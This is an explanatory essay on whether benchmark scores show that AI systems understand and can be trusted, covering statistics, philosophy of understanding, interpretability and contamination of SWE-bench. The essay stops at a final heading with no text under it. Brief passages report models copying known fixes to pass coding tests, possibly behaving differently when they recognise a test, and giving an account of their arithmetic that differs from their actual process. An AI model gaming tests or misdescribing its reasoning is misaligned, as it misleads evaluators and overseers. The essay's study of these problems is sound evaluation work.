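# Whether benchmark success shows that an AI system understands, and whether it can be trusted in open settings

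## What a benchmark score shows on its own

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and regulators read the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Some draw modest conclusions, such as that one program sorts photographs more accurately than another. Others go much further and conclude that a system reasons about law, understands medicine, is generally intelligent, or can deal with a company's customers unsupervised. A score that supports one of these claims may provide little evidence for another.

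Benchmarks came into AI research partly to curb overclaiming. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how years of such optimism left the American defence research agency DARPA unsure whether its funding had produced any progress. In the late 1980s DARPA began to pick a concrete problem, publish data for building a solution, and score every competitor on data that none of them had seen. Its first benchmark, on turning speech into text, showed in 1987 that the best AI of the day could not outperform plain statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on the image benchmark ImageNet by about 11 percentage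 points, and much of the field changed direction.

### Building, running and scoring a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a classic benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Competitors may use the training part however they like. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. In MNIST, the textbook example, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of images named correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

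Most benchmarks for large language models (systems trained to continue text) have no training data of their own. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of writing, and an evaluator then gives it questions, many of them from exams written for people. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, lists in order what the evaluator must decide first: why to run the test, what exactly to measure, which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score the output. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers. Open-ended answers need a marking scheme, which another language model often applies, and the Network advises checking a sample of these automatic marks against human ones.

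An AI agent is a language model that works over many steps, using software tools to make changes and adjusting to the results. The harness is the software around the model during a test, and it determines what the model sees, remembers and can use. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide also separates the transcript, a record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of whatever it was working on. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

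In one test that Anthropic sketches, a second language model plays a frustrated customer who wants a refund from the agent being tested. The agent has tools to look up the shop's policy, verify the customer's identity, pay a refund of up to 100 and send a confirmation. Code checks that the agent used the tools properly, that the refund went through and that the support ticket is closed, while a language model grades the agent's explanation and tone.

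Suppose a shop builds 500 test items of this kind from a random sample of last year's refund requests. Experienced staff decide the right outcome for each. The agent attempts every item once and gets 475 (95%) right.

### Five things the shop might conclude

In rising order of strength, the shop's managers could claim that:

1. The agent would score about the same on fresh requests of the same kind.
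2. It has the ability that the test names: it can handle refunds. This is a claim of competence, meaning that the agent does a kind of task well, whatever produces the performance.
3. It understands refunds. Understanding is a grasp of a subject that goes beyond competence on given tasks, though accounts differ on what it adds.
4. It is generally intelligent: it has ability across many kinds of task, including, on some definitions, the ability to learn new ones efficiently.
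5. It can act alone in an open setting, a place of use whose situations, people and goals nobody can list in advance.

The order is only rough, because a system could conceivably do well on its own without anything we should call understanding, so the claim about acting alone does not strictly include the others. But each claim on the list requires a premise that the one above it does not, and even for the claim about fresh requests, 475 correct answers provide most of the necessary support at best.

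### The hold-out principle

The claim about fresh requests rests on a piece of ordinary statistics. Call the system f, and let each item consist of an input x and a right answer y. Let ℓ be 1 when the system gets an item wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The error on the test is the average of ℓ over the n items:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The refund agent's test error is 25/500, or 5%. We want to estimate the system's average error over the whole source of the items, written $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. By the law of large numbers, the test error approaches this average as the sample grows. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are jointly sufficient for this: the items are independent of the system, so nobody trained it on them; they are independent draws from the same distribution; and there are enough of them. According to this hold-out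 principle, a score on randomly drawn, unseen items estimates performance only on further items from the same source.

Once a benchmark is public, it is hard to ensure that a system has not already seen the test items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now runs an evaluation programme that keeps models from seeing its test data before they are evaluated, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

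How good is the estimate? The usual formula for the standard error, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* sets out, is the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n. For results that are either right or wrong, with 95% right, the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05), about 0.218. Dividing by √500 gives 0.0097, just under one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 93% to about 97%. (That both figures are 95% is a coincidence. One is the agent's score; the other means that if the shop drew many fresh samples of 500 and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true rate.)

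NIST also distinguishes accuracy on these 500 items from accuracy on the larger population of similar items. Published scores often blur the two. The interval just computed is right for the larger population but too wide for the fixed list, because accuracy on that list doesn't depend on which items were sampled. Two models may differ clearly on the list even when the data don't show which would do better on the population. A shop that wants to know how a system will do with next month's customers needs the population figure and should accept its wider interval.

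### What the interval leaves out

The range of 93% to 97% reflects only chance variation in which items were drawn, and its calculation assumes that the three conditions hold. Suppose the shop had written ten versions of each of 50 basic requests. If the agent either passes or fails all ten versions of each request, the test is only as informative as one with 50 items, and the correct margin is about six points either side. If the shop's engineers adjusted the agent's instructions until it passed these items, the score is too high by an unknown amount, but the formula still gives a margin of two points either side.

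The interval also doesn't cover a change in where the cases come from. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to test a system and those it handles in use, and even quite small differences can matter. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet from scratch, following the original method for collecting pictures as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The newest models had a smaller drop, which is evidence against the explanation that a decade of competition had fitted models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attributed the loss to subtle differences in the data. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so a benchmark may still help a shop choose between two agents, but it helps less if the shop has to know whether one refund in twenty will go wrong or one in six.

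Refund requests will change from last year's because of new products, a revised returns policy or the weeks after Christmas. They will also change because dishonest customers will try to trick the system once they learn that it pays out.

Even when the requests keep coming from the same source, a single percentage leaves out important differences. It counts the 25 failures equally, whether the agent refused a fair claim or paid a thief. With one attempt per request, it also can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same 25 requests from one that fails any request one time in twenty. NIST found a similar contrast in real data. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions.

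### What the stronger claims need

The shop can conclude that the agent can handle refunds only if its test items require that ability and cover it. This property is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it entirely and still produce the same statistics. If 475 of the 500 requests deserved a refund, and the grader checked only whether the agent made the right choice to pay or refuse, a program that paid everybody without reading a word would also score 95%, with the same interval. Anthropic had a related problem when testing web search. A test containing only questions that call for a search rewards a model that searches for almost everything, so its team added questions that the model should answer from what it already knows. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent's score of 82% does not mean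 it has 82% of the intended capability, because that conversion requires an assessment of whether the grading captures the capability. The paper finds no such assessment for the widely used agent benchmarks it examines.

More items will not settle how broadly to describe the ability behind a score. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue if first examined after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, success on a set of legal questions fits "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied", and even narrower descriptions.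 These predict different results only on cases that the test does not contain. Using 50,000 refund items instead of 500 would shrink the shop's interval to a fifth of a point either side, but it would give no more reason to choose a broad description of the ability over a narrow one.

Inferring understanding from a score requires a further premise about what produces the competence or how far it extends. Two agents could handle ordinary refunds equally well, one by matching requests to familiar patterns and the other by some grasp of what a refund policy is for, and a test of 500 ordinary requests might not distinguish them. Inferring general intelligence requires the premise that the tasks on the test represent a great many tasks that are not on it. A refund test plainly cannot support that premise. A battery covering law, medicine and mathematics supports it better, but its designers still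 chose the subjects. If the definition of general intelligence includes learning, they would also have to show that the model learned something during the test rather than already knowing it.

Letting a system act alone requires different premises, about where it will be used and how much harm its mistakes could do. Reynolds traces a typical argument through four things: a model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product built on that model, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences under some policy. The benchmark score measures only the answers. Good evidence for each step need not add up to good evidence for the whole argument, because one study may end with a different system, population or outcome from the one the next study begins with. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented material because of their design, but Reynolds notes that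 a later evaluation found such material in more than 17% of queries. Even a correct reading of the score does not settle the decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the shop should also ask whether its rule for acting on the score reflects what it stands to gain and lose, treats groups of customers fairly, and avoids bad effects on the wider system.

A test can still be useful to the shop. The Network recommends that prompts, style of interaction and difficulty approximate real use, and Anthropic warns of false confidence when they don't. A closer match means a smaller inference from test results to performance in the shop, but someone still has to check that inference.

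### Why the same score reads differently for a classifier, a language model and a person

Researchers used to draw narrower conclusions from benchmark scores. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) observes that when a program sorts X-ray images well, nobody credits it with understanding vision. People conclude that it will do well on similar images, and they expect it to do worse if the images change. But when a language model does well on questions about game theory, people credit it with understanding the concepts of game theory.

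The change has a practical reason. An X-ray classifier's benchmark consists of samples of its one job, but a language model has no fixed job, so buyers want a score general enough to inform many uses. Freiesleben and Zezulka think tests of general capabilities can legitimately provide such a score if they are based on a tested theory of the capability. They also point out the irony that benchmarks are now used as evidence for grand claims about general intelligence, when DARPA adopted them to get away from such claims.

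The other reason is that the questions look like exam questions, and we trust exams to show what people understand. This trust is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. A student who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. An examiner can therefore write questions that test for the likely misunderstandings, and someone who passes very probably understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues have formalized this argument, which applies to a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

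Experiments are needed to establish whether models and people find the same questions hard, but NIST's figures for 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, hint that they may not. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST says that models and people may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged what people find hard. Only the first explanation would count against reading a model's exam result as one reads a student's, and these figures don't show which is right.

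## Deciding what "understanding" means in the claim

Suppose one of the shop's managers says that the refund agent understands refunds, and a colleague denies it. They may agree on every test result and disagree only about what "understands" means. Philosophers have argued over that since the first digital computers. Some of their accounts imply that more testing could settle the managers' disagreement, while others imply that no test could, because two systems might give identical answers even if only one of them understood anything.

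### Turing's conversation test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

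Turing expected that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from a person after five minutes. Machines have since met that standard. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a character. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time.

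The game is about thinking, but Turing brought in understanding when he answered an objection. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use oral exams to find out whether someone really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, it says, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up an "easy contrivance". He argued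 that anyone who still insisted on feeling the machine's thoughts would have to insist on feeling other people's too, whereas in ordinary life we politely assume that everyone thinks.

Turing's test is more demanding than a benchmark in one respect, because the examiner chooses each question in light of the last answer, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed in advance. Passing the test can be evidence of understanding, but failing it proves little because, as Turing granted, a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason.

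The obvious weakness lies in the judges. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and returning stock phrases. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges may also err the other way and reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. More suspicious questioning deals with some of this: Jones and Bergen's judges took ELIZA for the human only 23% of the time. Block went further and removed the judge altogether. On his repaired version of Turing's idea, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever, including remarks that nobody happens to make. (By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than learning new skills efficiently,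 which is closer to how the AI researcher François Chollet later defined the word.)

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block made the definition as strong as he could in order to refute it. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one party always talks sense. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine always replies sensibly, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing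 that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Block claims only that some ways of producing good answers don't count as intelligent. He would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, even if their minds turned out to work quite differently from ours.

Could anyone build the machine? Block starts from an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, quite arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

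$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might type. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences now multiply the possibilities, but the tree still has $10^{750}$ final branches. Even if the interrogator had just a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be $10^{150}$ final branches, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

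Block accepts that the numbers are absurd but replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible. This is a fair objection to a definition. If being intelligent simply meant being able to answer sensibly, an unintelligent machine that answered sensibly would be a contradiction, and we can describe one without contradiction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should also require the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block points out that this already concedes his main claim, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition fails. If the system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a test, some variant of his machine might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion completely, people might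 not. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, also rejects the concession, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters and its inner processes don't.

Unlike Block, someone judging an actual system wants to know whether that system is a table of stored answers. For open conversation, the number of possible exchanges practically rules that out. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, put the size of such models at billions to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A trillion is $10^{12}$, fewer than the $10^{15}$ sentences that Block guesses the interrogator might open with. A model that could reply sensibly to whatever people typed for an hour would have to construct its replies by a method that takes much less space than storing them.

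The count gives no such assurance about a benchmark. A table covering the shop's 500 refund requests needs only 500 entries and would fit on a phone. So although Block's machine is impossible to build for conversation, it is easy to build for a fixed test, and a model that was trained on the test items may come close to being such a machine. Testing on unseen items rules out plain lookup, but not everything like it. The more worrying possibility for a real system is a hybrid Block mentions, which combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's and might do as well as most people do when they get bored or misread a question.

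### The Chinese Room

Block thought that some kinds of processing would be rich enough for intelligence, though he admitted that he couldn't say much about what makes them rich. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program is enough, however rich. His target was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a reader knows that he didn't, and Schank's program could print the same answer. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story.

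Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and questions, and he is returning the answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word, and since a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, it doesn't understand either. In his terms, the symbols have a syntax (rules for arranging them) but no semantics (nothing they are about).

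In what Searle calls the systems reply, critics at Berkeley argued that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorize everything and do the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. The critics may respond that his head now holds two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, which have little to do with each other. Searle thinks the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

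The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer's symbols would be connected to things in the world if it controlled a robot that had a camera and limbs, moved about and hammered nails. Searle notes that this already gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he knows none of this and handles the symbols just as he did before.

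Searle's response to the systems reply assumes that if the man can't tell us what the story is about, nothing in his head understands it, which is what his critics deny. Searle complains in turn that their only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it answers well, and whether answering well is enough was the original question. I don't see a test that would change either side's mind, because the thought experiment stipulates that the system's answers are perfect.

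The shop's managers would therefore gain little by arguing about this kind of understanding. A colleague who says the refund agent doesn't understand in Searle's sense has not predicted that it will mishandle any refunds. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he thinks that something with the same causal powers as a brain could understand.

### Learning from text alone

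In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument, about what a system learns from rather than what a program is. They define "form" as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. A model that learns only from text is given only the forms, so they conclude that it has no way to learn what speakers intend by them.

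They illustrate the point with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, and it handles small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and it can't work out what to suggest from the old messages.

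Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its replies were useless. Today's chatbots give reasonable advice about bears, which counts against the prediction many readers took from the story. The argument still holds to some extent, because a modern model's training text contains a great deal of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat. Bender and Koller had in mind a situation for which the text provides no pattern, and such situations are hard to find when the text includes much of the internet.

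A bigger difficulty in applying the argument now is that current models often learn from more than text. Developers also train many of them on pictures and on signals such as whether a program the model wrote runs. Bender and Koller allowed that data of this kind might supply some meaning, so their claim depends on how the model learned. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) therefore overstates their position when it describes them as completely dismissive of the idea that language models understand anything.

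Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked 480 people who work on language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those surveyed, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed, and "non-trivial" is vague enough that two people could agree about every fact and still answer differently. According to *Understanding Understanding*, Mitchell and Krakauer conclude that we need to distinguish several modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's. They don't offer a definition that would resolve the disagreement.

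### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett argued that a system can be competent without understanding what it does, which he called competence without comprehension. In an interview with Big Think, he said that we send children to university to acquire comprehension because we think of it as the source of competence, and that we look down on drill and practice. He thought Darwin and Turing had both shown that this view gets the order backwards. Natural selection produces wings without understanding flight. A computer's basic parts need only distinguish a zero from a one, and with the right logic connecting them they can compute anything computable.

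Dennett thought comprehension was real. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, reviewed in Philosophy Now, he held that all of it arises from "uncomprehending competences" that combine over time into more competent, and so more comprehending, systems. Understanding therefore doesn't switch on at any one moment. Big Think quotes his example of a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She "sorta" understands her own sentence, and Dennett saw no principled line above which true comprehension begins, even for adults. *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) applies this to language in general. Children use words before they notice that they are doing so, and they gradually adjust what they mean to what other people mean. They can start without comprehension because it results from the practice.

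The same comment gives an example of a low degree of comprehension. A rat that falls ill once after eating a certain food will avoid its smell afterwards. In a sense the rat has a quickly updated model of what is dangerous, but it relies so mindlessly on the smell that anyone can trick it. Dennett calls the mechanism a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model. The rat does well as long as smell and poison go together, but its behaviour shows how little it has grasped when they are separated. A test for a refund agent could similarly, for instance, give an honest claim the wording that usually comes with fraud.

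Searle had already agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well and German less still. But he thought that some things, such as his car and his adding machine, clearly understand nothing, and he put the programmed computer with them, calling its understanding "zero". Dennett's continuum doesn't by itself refute this, since a continuum can start at zero. But it does mean that someone who puts today's language models at zero, and a child above zero, should say which of the child's abilities makes the difference. Searle attributes the difference to a biological power to produce mental states rather than to any ability.

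Dennett's view doesn't establish that language models understand, either. He warned against inferring similar minds from similar behaviour, even for chimpanzees, and recommended that investigators start by assuming that human-level comprehension is absent. A high exam score would not settle how much a model comprehends until someone found out how far its competence extended and how easily it failed.

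### Looking inside the model

Block said that the processing matters but didn't specify what would make it rich enough. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks carry out their computations, offers some possible answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections, look for internal structures that make this possible, and propose three levels of understanding.

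At the first, which they call conceptual understanding, a model has a single internal feature that connects the many ways one thing can show up. A feature is roughly a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic found one in a Claude model that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English text, Japanese text or a photograph. When the researchers turned it up far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Finding a pattern that matches a concept shows only that the network contains the information, but if changing the pattern also changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the network uses it.

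The second level is understanding of the state of the world, in which a model connects features into facts and tracks changes. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, the network's next moves were mostly legal for the altered position. This bears on Bender and Koller's argument, since the network had learned only from sequences of symbols. It had plainly picked up more than which move tends to follow which, though a defender of Bender and Koller's view can say that an internal board still isn't about any real board.

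At the third level, principled understanding, a model stops relying on a collection of memorized facts and uses a compact procedure that produces them all. The clearest example comes from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied a small network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. At first the network memorized its examples, something like Block's table, and failed on the rest. After much more training it got the remaining sums right as well, and the researchers found that it was converting the numbers into waves and combining them with trigonometric identities. Its score on the training examples was almost perfect in both periods, so only testing it on unseen sums or examining its internal workings would have revealed the change.

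The mechanisms in larger models are less tidy. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach it. A good explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence about the process behind its answer. Beckmann and Queloz regard such parallel mechanisms, in which shallow shortcuts may run beside more general procedures, as a reason to think that any understanding in these models is very unlike ours. They would rather study how the models work than give a yes-or-no answer about whether they understand.

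The main objection is that all this covers very little of what models do. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) observes that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. His examples are a place (Paris), an object (the Golden Gate Bridge) and addition. He thinks such cases may partly support the idea that models really possess capabilities, but that it will remain unconvincing until someone can reliably connect internal structures to something as complex as reasoning. This seems right to me for the refund agent. Finding a feature for "refund" would show that the model connects different ways of asking for money back, but not whether the agent weighs a customer's story against the returns policy.

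No such finding could satisfy a critic like Searle, who held that even a complete simulation of a brain isn't enough for understanding, let alone a few well-chosen features. In one reply to his Chinese Room argument, a program simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a man could copy the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

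### What to look for under each account

The accounts ask for different evidence, and a benchmark can provide only some of it.

| Account | Would count for understanding | Would count against | Could a benchmark supply it? | Does it predict behaviour in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Sensible answers under free questioning | Answers that fall apart on follow-up, though failing the game is not decisive | In part, since fixed items can't follow up | Yes for similar questioning, less clearly for actions |
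| Block | Processing rich enough to work out answers, in a sense he leaves open | Stored answers or a bag of tricks | Unseen items can rule out plain lookup, but not every trick | Yes where answers are stored: expect failure off the list |
| Searle | Causal powers like those of a brain | Nothing in the system beyond a running program | No | No |
| Bender and Koller | Learning that connects words to things or intentions | Learning from form alone | No, because it depends on the training | To a degree: expect trouble where text offers no pattern |
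| Dennett | Competence that holds up when familiar cues mislead | Competence that is easy to trick | Yes, if its authors vary the cues | Yes, by degrees |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Features, tracked facts and general procedures that drive behaviour | Memorized cases or unconnected shortcuts | No, it takes access to the model's internals | Yes for the behaviours that researchers have traced |

A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't inspect the internals or the training data, so it can only test behaviour. It can still test more than the original 500 items. If the manager means that the agent will cope with cases unlike last year's, her colleague can write some, such as a gift bought in a sale that the recipient returns after the policy has changed. He can also reword a claim without changing its facts, or change only the fact that decides it. The results would bear on understanding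 in the senses Turing and Dennett meant. If he is denying understanding in Searle's sense, the results shouldn't change his opinion, but the shop can decide about its refunds even if he still holds it.

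## Checking the score and what the benchmark measures

The managers' argument begins with a score, whatever they mean by understanding, and that score may be wrong. The model may have seen the questions in training, the answer key may contain errors, or the scoring rule may reward the wrong thing. The model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. If the score is sound, the managers can then ask whether the test measures the ability it is named for.

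### Contamination and how to detect it

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It breaks the hold-out principle, so the score no longer estimates performance on fresh items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Many benchmarks consist of public material, and developers train models on much of what is public.

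SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems that programmers reported in public software projects and then fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI released this set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

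OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested for contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 was given the problem and the official fix, and it had 15 turns to get details from the other model. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini reproduced details of both when given only a problem's ID.

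A model that recites a fix must have seen it in training, but its score may not have depended on that. A model that fails to recite the fix may still have learned something useful. A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence that it used what it learned in training. On one problem, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that the project might have added such a setting around version 4.1, and it included one. The same model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

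Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly when researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and consider contamination the likely reason. The size of the drop shows how much contamination raised the original score, but only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, subtle differences in the new pictures seem to have been enough to lower the scores. A drop is stronger evidence of contamination if some models lose much more than others, because harder questions should affect them all.

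Benchmark authors can keep some items private and add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the benchmark file and remove it from their training data. Bean and colleagues describe a slower process that neither precaution prevents. Developers keep whichever techniques raise the score, so over the years their methods come to fit the benchmark even if no model trains on its items.

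### Errors in the tests

OpenAI also checked whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified were fair. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

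The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If they are practically impossible, a model working only from the description could score at most about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so flawed problems could account for most of their remaining failures. Further progress would increasingly come from models that had seen the fixes, and OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

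OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's separate audit, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two audits are roughly compatible.

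The easy tasks, by contrast, push the score up. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault engineers named most often was weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. The best model in OpenAI's account passed 80.3% of the tasks, about 587, and failed 144. The lower count of broken tasks is 200, so the model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may come from knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes. We therefore can't treat the published score as a safe minimum for what the model can do.

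Developers can also report their results in misleading ways. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) recount that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said Meta's team had used different versions of its Llama 4 model on different benchmarks to get better results. A buyer who reads those scores together isn't seeing the performance of any single model. Branford and Kraft also criticize OpenAI for secretly funding FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, before advertising its o3 model's results on it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. That arrangement is a good reason to want an independent test, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the promise.

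### Counting a cheat as a failure or a success

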